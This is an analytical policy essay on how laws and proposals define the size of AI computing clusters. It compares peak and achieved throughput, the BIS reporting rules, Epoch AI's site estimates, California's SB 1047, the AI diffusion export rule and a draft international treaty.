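### A legal size that depends on the job

Suppose a law covered clusters with an achieved throughput above 4 × 10^19 operations per second, which is what a cluster with a peak of 10^20 delivers at 40 percent utilization. A company owns a cluster of 150,000 H100s with a combined 16-bit peak of 1.48 × 10^20. With well-tuned software, the cluster might run at 40 percent and deliver 5.9 × 10^19, so the company would have to report it. With poor software, it might run at 20 percent and deliver 3.0 × 10^19, so the company would not have to report it, even though it could improve the software at any time.

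Changing a single setting can more than double a cluster's achieved throughput. A team at Nvidia was training a robotics model on 256 H100s when the counters showed unexpectedly low utilization. Someone had left a debugging option on, which made the GPUs wait for extra checks whenever they exchanged data. Turning it off made utilization 2.5 times as high. Under a law based on achieved throughput, the cluster's legal size would have grown by the same factor, with no new hardware.

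A company could also lower its measured throughput on purpose to avoid the reporting requirement. Doing so all year would be expensive because it would waste much of the cluster, but the company might need to do it only during the official measurement. It could schedule an inefficient job for that period, or use the cluster to run finished models, which often keeps chips waiting for data from memory. NVIDIA notes that a low MFU does not show whether the lost time went to communication, idle chips or work that the measure ignores. An official would therefore have trouble proving that a low figure was deliberate.

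Peak performance avoids this problem because it describes the hardware. Clear drafting can deal with owners who lower power limits or split up their networks, but a rule on how well owners must run their machines would be much harder to write.

### Where peak misleads

Peak performance overstates what every real cluster can do, by an amount that depends on utilization. Utilization varies by a factor of two or more, so two owners with the same legal figure may need very different amounts of time to train the same model. A uniform overstatement would matter little, because lawmakers could allow for it when choosing the threshold. If every cluster ran at 40 percent utilization, a peak of 10^20 operations per second would always correspond to 4 × 10^19 achieved.

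Using peak performance seems acceptable for a reporting requirement. BIS wanted to know who had the hardware to develop an advanced model, and a company with inefficient software still has the hardware. Counting such companies gives officials some unnecessary reports, but it also covers those that later fix their software. However, peak performance is a poor basis for predicting when a model will be finished, and an official who took 11.6 days as a realistic training time would be wrong by weeks.

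Peak also ignores how fast data moves between memory and processors. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that when this speed limits a job, MFU drops even though the GPU may still appear busy. Two chips with the same peak can therefore perform very differently on such a job. This objection is stronger for clusters that run finished models than for clusters that train them, because large-scale training is typically limited by arithmetic, according to the same paper. Training on long texts may be an exception, as Beam's later stages suggest.

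Peak performance also doesn't account for network quality. Any cluster that meets the order's networking condition gets its full rating, whether its network is barely adequate or excellent. Adjusting the rating would require a formula for how much each network slows training, but the slowdown depends on the model and on how its developer divides the work. American export controls once included such an adjustment, and officials later dropped it.

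A more awkward objection is that peak favors some chip designs over others. Li and colleagues found that ratings projected from data sheets differed from ratings calibrated in practice by 74 percent for AMD's MI300X and by 31 percent in the opposite direction for Huawei's Ascend 910B. This evidence is weak because the researchers are promoting their own unit of computing power, the unit covers more than arithmetic speed, and others cannot reproduce the calibrated ratings from the data sheets.

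Supercomputers provide better evidence. The TOP500 ranking lists each machine's theoretical peak next to its speed on Linpack, which solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The figures for LineShine, a Chinese machine, come from TOP500 (2026), and those for El Capitan, an American one, from TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Speeds are in petaflops.

| Machine | Measured speed | Theoretical peak | Measured as a share of peak |
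|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 2,736 | 80% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 2,821 | 64% |

El Capitan has the higher peak, but LineShine is more than a fifth faster on the test, so a law based on peak would rank them in the wrong order, at least for this kind of work. LineShine runs entirely on general-purpose processors, while El Capitan relies on chips that combine such processors with GPUs.

Using peak instead of achieved throughput matters more when the law bans exports than when it only requires a report. Under a ban, a manufacturer whose chips fall well short of their peak may lose sales to a competitor with more efficient chips. A reporting rule only makes the owner of the less efficient chips report somewhat earlier.

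### A standard benchmark instead

An alternative would be to rate every cluster by its measured speed on one standard test, as the TOP500 does in its measured column. The result would not depend on the owner's models, and it would reflect limits that peak ignores, including chips that slow down to save power.

To use achieved throughput, lawmakers would have to choose a test, and for some machines the choice of test changes the result more than the choice of number format changes peak. El Capitan reaches 1.809 exaflops (10^18 operations per second) on Linpack. It reaches 16.7 exaflops on a version that allows shorter number formats, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian report on the November 2026 list. On HPCG, a test that depends heavily on memory and communication, it reaches 0.017 exaflops, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).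 The highest of the three results is about 960 times the lowest.

The ranking of machines also changes with the benchmark. Japan's Fugaku is not among the five machines that exceed one exaflop on Linpack, but it ranks third on HPCG, ahead of Frontier, which is one of those five.

Linpack would be a bad measure of AI clusters because it uses 64-bit arithmetic. About 101,000 H100s have a 16-bit peak of 10^20 operations per second and a 64-bit peak of 6.8 exaflops. 25,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs have the same 16-bit peak, but their ordinary 64-bit peak is 0.83 exaflops. The Rubin cluster would probably score about an eighth as high on Linpack, even though the two clusters have the same 16-bit peak, which matters more for training.

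A test designed for AI, such as training a standard model for an hour, would avoid that problem. Unlike peak, it would also not require the law to choose a number format, because training a given model on a given number of tokens takes the same number of operations in any format. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, for example, a run in FP4 can have an MFU above 100 percent when measured against the chip's BF16 peak. At 50,000 tokens per second, the 8-billion-parameter model would have an MFU of 116 percent by the BF16 rating and 29 percent by the FP4 rating, but its achieved throughput would be 2,900 trillion operations per second either way. The test would still have to prevent owners from gaining speed by training a worse model.

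The cost of testing is not a serious obstacle. Heim and Koessler assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, so one hour on 101,000 of them would cost about $182,000. That is very little for a company with a cluster that size, although stopping a large training run for the test would be a nuisance.

Incentives are a bigger problem. The TOP500 works because owners want a high score and spend time tuning their machines to get one. Under a reporting law, some owners would want a low score, and any owner could get one on purpose, so the test would be a poor way to identify large clusters. Officials could run the test themselves, but they would need access to the site and enough expertise to notice if the owner had slowed the machines down.

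Participation in the TOP500 is also voluntary, and many of the largest machines are missing. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several exaflop-class systems but no longer took part. LineShine entered the list at number one the following June. AI companies mostly don't take part either. If Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s ran Linpack as efficiently as El Capitan, it would reach about 5.5 exaflops, two and a half times LineShine's score, but it is not among the five machines on the list above one exaflop.

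The 500 machines on the November 2026 list together total only 19.57 exaflops, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report. Only 27 of them were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. A law could make testing compulsory, but it would first have to identify which clusters to test, most simply by their theoretical peak performance.

A compulsory test would also come too late to give BIS the advance notice it wanted. Germany's JUPITER received its official score of exactly one exaflop only after it was fully installed. If reporting depended on a test result, a company could spend months building a cluster before anyone knew whether it was reportable.

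Measured speed would be more useful after a company has reported. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have sent follow-up questions to every company that reported a large cluster, with answers due in 30 days. It could have asked for the throughput of recent training jobs, along with the counter readings and how the throughput was calculated. Peak performance would still have determined who had to report, and officials would have learned from the answers whether a cluster at the threshold needed one month or two to train a model with 10^26 operations.

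## Which companies and clusters the trigger reached

Few clusters came near the 2023 order's threshold while the order was in force. The best-known candidate, the Colossus site built by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), was about 1 percent short of it on the dense 16-bit rating. By late November 2026, when the reporting requirement no longer applied, at least 26 sites were over the threshold on the same rating, and the largest had about 15 times the threshold capacity.

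### The January 2024 survey

BIS first imposed the reporting duty through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. According to the Federal Register, it surveyed companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could threaten security. BIS called this a pilot survey in its September 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*.

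BIS chose the survey's recipients based on their models, so a company that owned a large cluster but trained nothing on it may never have received the survey. BIS also ran the survey only once, and the September notice mentions no other collection. A cluster that started operating later in 2024 may therefore have gone unreported unless its owner had already described the plan in January. The answers are confidential, so outsiders do not know whether any company reported a cluster.

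### Quarterly reports under the proposed rule

The 2024 proposed rule would have replaced the survey with a routine:

1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS about any large cluster or training run it planned in the next six months. An April notice would cover plans up to 15 October.
2. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
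3. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it. It would have seven days to answer any further questions that BIS asked to clarify its responses.
4. For the seven quarters after a notice, a company with nothing new to report would send an email confirming that. After seven such emails in a row, it could stop until it had new plans.

A company that gave notice in April 2025 and then did nothing reportable would therefore have kept writing to BIS until January 2027.

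This procedure suits a training run, which ends, better than a cluster that keeps operating. The proposed regulation applies to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. A company does each of these once, whereas the order also covers anyone who possesses a cluster. Read literally, the regulation would let the owner of a running cluster report nothing new for seven quarters and then stop reporting, even though the cluster was still running. But BIS's introduction to the rule requires reports for as long as a company "continues to meet the reporting requirements".

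The follow-up questions have a similar gap. The regulation requires them to address model development, the ownership and protection of model weights, safety test results, and other safety or national security matters. It does not list a cluster's location or total computing power, the two details the order specifically demanded. BIS could have asked for them anyway, since the list is not exhaustive.

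### Zero to 15 companies

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The range is strangely wide, given that BIS had surveyed the leading developers eight months earlier. BIS may not have wanted to reveal what the developers had told it, or it may not have known how many other companies owned large clusters.

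The estimated total burden was 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that averages 333 hours each, or about 83 hours per quarter. This is the lowest average the estimate allows, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) describes it as the maximum for each company. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours.

The Chamber argued that the estimate was still too low, because a report would need input from legal, business and safety-testing teams as well as the people who run the computers. That is plausible for a company that develops models. A company that only owns a cluster would have much less to report, since it can calculate the cluster's peak performance from its chip purchases and has no safety tests to describe.

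### What commenters said about clusters

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 under docket number BIS-2024-0047. It had asked specifically about its technical conditions, including the new 300 Gbit/s networking limit. The main trade groups said little about them, and none of the three discussed below mentioned number formats, the networking limit or the lack of a location test, although these decide whether a company has to report.

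The Computer & Communications Industry Association's (CCIA) *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) called the reporting duty unclear for a cluster that a company had already reported. It proposed that the owner should only have to confirm that the cluster was still operating. The Chamber and the Software & Information Industry Association, in the latter's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), also wanted this clarified. BIS's introduction promises a "simple notification" for companies with no changes, but the regulation itself does not include that promise. CCIA's wording would have fixed this with almost no burden on anyone.

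All three groups wanted fewer reports. The Chamber asked for one a year, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted two. The difference matters because each report covers only the next six months of plans. Two reports a year would cover the whole year, but with one report each April, a company would not have to mention its plans for the following winter until that winter was over.

Sites can grow a lot in that time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that capacity at Lake Mariner, a site Anthropic uses, jumped from the equivalent of 59,000 H100s to 293,000 on 31 October 2026. An annual April report on plans up to mid-October could have left this out. The gap would be smaller if BIS treated construction as "developing" a cluster, because construction takes longer than six months. Two reports a year seem a reasonable compromise, though a company whose plans changed just after a report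 could wait up to six months before telling BIS.

CCIA and SIIA also asked for one consistent way to measure computing power. Both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. SIIA describes these as a method for calculating how much compute a model takes, which is a total for a training run, so they would not tell an owner how to rate a cluster. BIS had already gone further for clusters by counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations and excluding sparsity. The trade groups were right that the rule needed a consistent method, but for clusters it still had to specify the number format.

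The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) objected to computing thresholds altogether. The center, part of a Washington think tank, argued that some models trained with a lot of computing power could be harmless, while smaller, better ones could be dangerous. It wanted BIS to base the thresholds on performance instead, in line with draft guidelines from the government's AI Safety Institute.

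This criticism of the model trigger has some merit, but it does not apply to clusters. A cluster has no capabilities to test until someone trains a model on it, and BIS wanted to hear about clusters before they existed. The center accepted that data on the American AI industry would help the government understand the country's capabilities, and cluster reports provide such data.

In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) proposed expanding reporting through a national registry of large groups of advanced chips. Chaudhry was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Datacenters would list the model and number of their chips and their total computing power, and chip makers would report large sales so that officials could compare the two sets of records.

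The registry would have used the 2023 order's definition, quoted in full, so the same disputes over datacenters and number formats would have arisen. The chip list is the better idea because an official who knew the number of chips of each model could calculate the peak in any format, without relying on the owner's choice of format.

Estimates of a cluster's computing capacity depend heavily on knowing which chips it contains. In November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from the equivalent of 97,000 H100s to 53,000 because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts.

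An inventory of chips is also commercially sensitive, and BIS planned to collect notices by email. SIIA warned that if a company emailed an encrypted file and then its password, anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. That is a good reason to build a secure portal, which BIS would have needed for safety-test results anyway.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommends a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties. This could have let BIS learn about clusters that their owners had failed to declare.

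### After the revocation

BIS never finalized the rule. It had cited as its authority the Defense Production Act, the 2023 order, and Executive Order 13603, which delegates powers under the Act. In January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had also set the thresholds and contained the instruction to collect reports. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal, but in practice it would have to start again.

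The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports and urged Congress to authorize them explicitly. If Congress had done so, a new president could not have ended the reporting duty by revoking an executive order.

### Colossus and the threshold

Colossus was widely reported to have 100,000 H100s in 2024. At the dense 16-bit rating, its peak would be:

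100,000 × 989 trillion = 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second

That is just under the threshold of 10^20. About 1,100 more chips would have taken it over. Almost any other way of rating the same machines also puts it over:

| Rating used for 100,000 H100s | Peak (operations per second) | At least 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 9.9 × 10^19 | No |
| 16-bit, dense, plus general-purpose units | 1.06 × 10^20 | Yes |
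| 16-bit, sparse | 1.98 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.98 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3.96 × 10^20 | Yes |

With a margin this thin, the chip count has to be exact, but the public figure is approximate. Epoch AI lists the site's capacity as equivalent to 25,000 H100s on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September. It rounds these figures to two digits, so the second could be anywhere from about 99,500 to 105,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists Musk's posts on X among its sources for the Colossus sites, so the count may well come from a round number the owner gave. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether Colossus met the definition in 16-bit terms.

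In 8-bit terms, the site had about twice the threshold capacity, so a few thousand chips make no difference to whether it exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers without sparsity, which makes this the more realistic rating for a training cluster, though that was easier to dispute in 2024.

Epoch AI next lists Colossus at 200,000 H100s on 17 February 2025, which exceeds the threshold on every rating in the table. Trump had revoked the order four weeks earlier. If the proposed rule had been in force, xAI would probably have had to report the planned expansion in its notice of 15 October 2024, which would have covered plans up to mid-April 2025.

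### Other sites before the revocation

Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, based on the H100's dense 8-bit rating of 1,979 trillion operations per second. A site reaches 10^20 8-bit operations per second at about 50,500 H100-equivalents. It needs about 101,000 to reach the same number of 16-bit operations, provided its chips run half as fast in 16 bits as in 8.

Before 20 January 2025, six sites in the data were over the lower figure, and none was clearly over the higher one:

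| Site | Owner | First date over the 8-bit threshold | H100-equivalents | 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papillion | Google | August 2024 | 80,000 | 1.6 × 10^20 |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | September 2024 | 100,000 | 2.0 × 10^20 |
| New Albany | Google | September 2024 | 54,000 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| STACK NVA02 | Not given | October 2024 | 61,000 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Omaha | Google | November 2024 | 65,000 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
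| Goodyear | Microsoft | January 2025 | 58,000 | 1.1 × 10^20 |

Figures for Google's sites are harder to convert to 16-bit terms because Google gives some of its older TPUs the same rating in BF16 and FP8. If Epoch AI used that FP8 rating, halving the figure for 16 bits would be wrong, and Papillion might have been over the threshold in 16-bit terms too.

BIS's range of zero to 15 companies fits these figures, and the true number was probably near the low end. The country may have had no reportable clusters if performance is measured at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, perhaps three or four companies had one, and any companies planning one would also count.

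### How many sites exceed it now

Epoch AI's June 2026 data and later updates show at least 26 sites with more than 101,000 H100-equivalents by late November, which puts them above 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision. In June, Epoch AI expected eight more sites to pass that level by early December. One of them, QTS Cedar Rapids, was due to have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November but is not among the five largest sites at the end of that month, so it evidently did not open on schedule. If the other seven did, the total would be 33. At 8-bit precision, at least 37 sites are over the threshold.

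The five largest, in Epoch AI's estimates from the end of November, are well clear of it:

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 10^20, 16-bit | Multiple of 10^20, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 15 | 29 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 10 | 20 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 8 | 16 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 8 | 15 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 8 | 15 |

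Using FP4 ratings would raise some of these multiples much further. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, and the rest of its capacity is equivalent to about 100,800 GB200 GPUs. If the B300s have the same FP4 rating as the GB300's GPUs, the site's dense FP4 peak is about 5.5 × 10^21 operations per second, or 55 times the threshold.

These counts are of Epoch AI's sites. The buildings at a site may not share a network, so a site is not always a cluster in the legal sense. If each building counted separately, some of the smaller sites would drop off the list. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also cautions that a site may be split among several users and jobs, though that would not matter under the order's definition as long as the machines were connected.

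The estimates are rough. Epoch AI often works out a site's power from its cooling equipment and then infers the chips from the power. It estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If all 26 estimates were 1.4 times too high, about 21 sites would still be over the threshold. A wrong guess about the chips can cause a larger error. In June, Epoch AI estimated that an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, China, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents, but a copy of its September data published by Globaia (2026) shows about 32,000. The count of 26 excludes that site.

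The count of 26 is more likely to be too low than too high, because missing sites probably matter more than overestimates. Epoch AI believes its data cover 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. It has looked hardest for the biggest sites, however, and in *Largest AI Data Center*, its analysis of the trend, it says it is unlikely that many larger ones remain undiscovered. The figure for Colossus 2 is therefore a fairly good guide to the maximum.

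### What growth does to a fixed number

Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Starting from Colossus at 100,000 H100s, 27 months of growth at that rate gives:

100,000 × 2^(27 ÷ 7) = 1.45 million

In late November 2026, Colossus 2 had a theoretical 16-bit peak of about 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had forecast a similar capacity for 2026, at 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Running at its full peak, Colossus 2 would perform the 10^26 operations of the model threshold in about 19 hours, compared with 11.6 days for a cluster at exactly 10^20 operations per second.

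A regulator who wanted to cover only the largest clusters would have to keep raising the threshold to match this trend. The order required the Commerce Department to update its figures regularly, but even annual updates would be too slow, because the record more than triples in a year. A threshold raised at the same rate since September 2024 would now be about 1.5 × 10^21, and Colossus 2 would be the only site near it.

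A fixed threshold arguably suits BIS's stated aim, which was to learn how many American companies have the hardware to develop dual-use foundation models. A cluster that could train such a model in 2024 can still train it now, even if other clusters have become much larger. The fixed threshold also hasn't covered many companies. Eight named owners account for 25 of the 26 sites: Google has seven, Meta six, Microsoft four, Amazon three and SpaceXAI two, while Oracle, CoreWeave and Fluidstack have one each. The last site is in Malaysia, and Epoch AI does not name its owner. After two years of very fast growth, the number of reporting companies is still well within BIS's estimate of 15, even if the real number is somewhat higher than eight.

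The number of companies covered will presumably rise as chips improve, since 25,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs now provide the computing capacity that took 101,000 H100s. At some point the reports would include companies of little interest to national security officials, and BIS would have to raise the threshold. BIS could wait until then, because each report would include the cluster's total capacity if BIS asked for it, as the order required, and officials could use that figure to distinguish large clusters from small ones.

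Raising the threshold too quickly would also exclude companies with large total capacity if the definition counts each site separately. At 10^21 16-bit operations per second, only Colossus 2 and Abilene would still qualify, and Abilene would exceed the threshold by only about 1 percent. Google would have nothing to report, even though its seven sites together have about 1.28 million H100-equivalents, more than Abilene, and it has already trained a model across several datacenters.

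## Other ways that laws and proposals define cluster size

Lawmakers and researchers have measured AI computing capacity differently from the 2023 order. California's legislature copied the order's definition with a few changes, and BIS limited the total performance of the chips that a country could import. A group of researchers proposed a limit of 16 H100s, while Congress and the Trump administration have measured capacity in megawatts. These measures serve different purposes, so a threshold from one law may be useless in another.

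### California's version of the definition

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have required companies that rent out large clusters to check on customers who might train such a model. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a "computing cluster" as a set of machines with three properties:

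- The machines are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second".
- They have a theoretical maximum capacity of "at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second".
- They "can be used for training artificial intelligence".

An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee contains the same wording. Most of it comes from the order, but the bill omits the requirement that the machines be in a single datacenter. BIS also dropped that requirement in its 2024 proposed rule. The words "at least" mean that a cluster with a capacity of exactly 10^20 operations per second meets the threshold.

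The change from "for training AI" to "can be used for training" matters more. It makes clear that the bill covers a cluster that only runs finished models, as long as its owner could train on it. But the phrase about training now describes the machines instead of the capacity, which removes the best textual argument for counting only the number formats that developers train in. The bill doesn't mention formats or sparsity, so an official could have used the highest rating in any format.

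The order required owners to tell the government about their clusters. SB 1047 did not. Its duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which for a new model meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The cluster's operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
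- keep the internet addresses the customer used, with the date and time of each access
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to promptly shut down the customer's training runs and models

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls these "know your customer" requirements, a term from banking. They would not have affected a company that used its whole cluster itself, because it had no customers to check.

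An operator would have had trouble telling when the duties applied, because the cost of 10^26 operations depends on how a customer trains. At 40 percent of the H100's dense 16-bit peak, it takes:

10^26 ÷ (0.40 × 989 × 10^12) ÷ 3,600 = 70 million H100-hours

At the rental price of $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the training costs $126 million. At 40 percent of the 8-bit peak, it costs $63 million, and the model is not covered. An operator would therefore have needed to know the customer's number format, and perhaps its utilization, to determine whether it had to ask for the customer's name.

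The penalties were small. An operator faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The maximum fine for a first violation is less than the price of two H100s. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order the operator to comply.

The bill required a state agency to update the model threshold every year from 2027, but not the cluster threshold. California would probably have needed a new law to change the 10^20 figure, whereas the order let the Commerce Department revise it.

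Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He did not criticize the cluster definition, and his objection hardly applies to it, because operators don't judge how dangerous a model is when they check their customers.

### Limits on a country's chips

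In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule on "AI diffusion" to control where in the world companies could build large amounts of AI computing capacity. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the aim as making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan and Germany, faced few limits. BIS would normally refuse licenses for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country received an allocation measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate multiplied by the bit length of the number format. The rule added up the TPP of all the chips.

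The table shows the main totals in the text of AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The last two columns convert them to H100s and 16-bit operations per second.

| Total | TPP | H100s | 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment that an exporter had to report in advance under the small-order exception | 3,200,000 | 200 | 2.0 × 10^17 |
| Yearly limit for one buyer under that exception | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 1.7 × 10^18 |
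| Level at which exporters had to file a certificate for a buyer from an allied country | 253,000,000 | 16,000 | 1.6 × 10^19 |
| One country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 4.9 × 10^19 |
| Allocation for a country that gave the US security assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 | 9.9 × 10^19 |

By 16-bit ratings, a country's entire three-year allocation was therefore about half the capacity of the smallest cluster reportable under the order. The doubled allocation fell just short of the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

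Because TPP uses a chip's highest dense value across formats, an exporter did not have to choose a number format or decide whether to count sparsity. The rule also applied TPP to clusters, requiring an exporter using one of the notification procedures to give a cluster's computing power as the "aggregate TPP of all chips used in the cluster", counted as if the cluster were complete. The rule therefore specified both the number format and how to count unfinished clusters, which the order did not.

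The rule was also clearer about corporate groups. Its small-order exception treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a firm could not multiply its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. For one kind of authorization, the rule defined a data center as a facility or "facilities" housing a networked computer system of several racks. The plural would presumably let a campus count as one data center.

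The country totals were less reliable. The rule describes an allocation as an installed base, meaning the chips present in a country, but BIS planned to count only the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025. That would have left out older chips and, apparently, small orders, which needed no license. Under the exception for small orders, thirty buyers could each have imported 1,700 H100s in a year and together exceeded the country's allocation for all three years.

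BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) adds that chips belonging to companies with a special security authorization did not count toward the country's total. These companies had their own limits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. One kind of authorization let a company buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027 for use in a particular country, more than six times that country's own allocation.

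Another kind of authorization, for companies based in the United States and allied countries, set limits as percentages of a company's total AI computing power. A company could place at most 25 percent of that total outside the allied countries, and less than 7 percent in any one country there. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 250,000 outside the allied countries, but fewer than 70,000 in any one country there. Percentage limits don't go out of date as chips improve, but to check compliance, officials need to know the company's worldwide total, which is much more information than an export license provides.

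The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, according to BIS (2025), but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 120 days after publication. On 12 May, just before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*.

### A limit of 16 H100s

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban large training runs and put nearly all AI chips under international monitoring. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge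 that the political will does not yet exist.

The draft uses the H100-equivalent as a legal unit, defined as 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 or a TPP of 15,824. Any "covered chip cluster" would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. A cluster is covered if its "computing capacity or accelerator memory" is greater than that of 16 H100s, which together have a peak of 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. The order's threshold is far higher:

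10^20 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = about 6,300 times

Two ordinary eight-GPU H100 servers have exactly 16 H100-equivalents and would not be covered, but adding a third server in the same building would make all three a covered cluster. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 racks has about 180 H100-equivalents.

Unlike the order, the paper derives its cluster threshold from its training thresholds. The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s would reach the first level in 7.3 days and the second in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore evade the approval requirement fairly easily, but breaking the ban would take much longer.

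The same method would have given the order a much lower cluster threshold. If the aim had been that no unreported cluster could perform 10^26 operations within two years at 50 percent utilization, the threshold would have been:

10^26 ÷ (0.50 × 63 million seconds) = 3.2 × 10^18 operations per second

That is about a thirtieth of 10^20, or 1,600 H100s by their 8-bit rating.

The treaty's networking test is also much broader than the order's. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Because the links are added up, an owner can't avoid the speed threshold by splitting one fast connection into several slow ones. The last condition would cover training over slow links with methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo.

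The memory test covers chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. If a chip had the H100's speed and twice its memory, it would take half as many of them as H100s to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues included this test to make it harder to train a model secretly across many small groups of chips.

The definition covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster". Read literally, this includes any 17 H100s in the world, even if they aren't connected. The commentary refers to interconnected chips, so the drafters clearly meant something narrower. The unit, H100-equivalents, is also ambiguous, because its two definitions agree for the H100 but not for newer chips. A Rubin GPU counts as 4.0 H100-equivalents by its 16-bit rating and 8.8 by its TPP, so the limit is either three Rubin GPUs or one. Epoch AI avoids this by using only 8-bit ratings for its unit of the same name.

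Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They chose a cluster size large enough to exclude hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the draft, a technical body could revise the numbers, and in an emergency its director could change the cluster size immediately for 30 days.

The greatest difficulty is finding clusters this small. According to the paper, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000, detection is uncertain at 1,000, and the search would probably become quite difficult below 100. Governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews, inspections and whistleblowers. The order's threshold of about 101,000 H100s was in the range that outsiders can find without any of these.

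### Megawatts

Several federal measures define large datacenters by the electricity they use. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), covers a facility that needs "greater than 100 megawatts (MW) of new load" for AI training, running models, or two related uses. These projects qualify for faster permits and possibly for loans, grants and tax incentives. Developers therefore have a reason to exceed the threshold, whereas owners may want to stay below a threshold that triggers a reporting duty.

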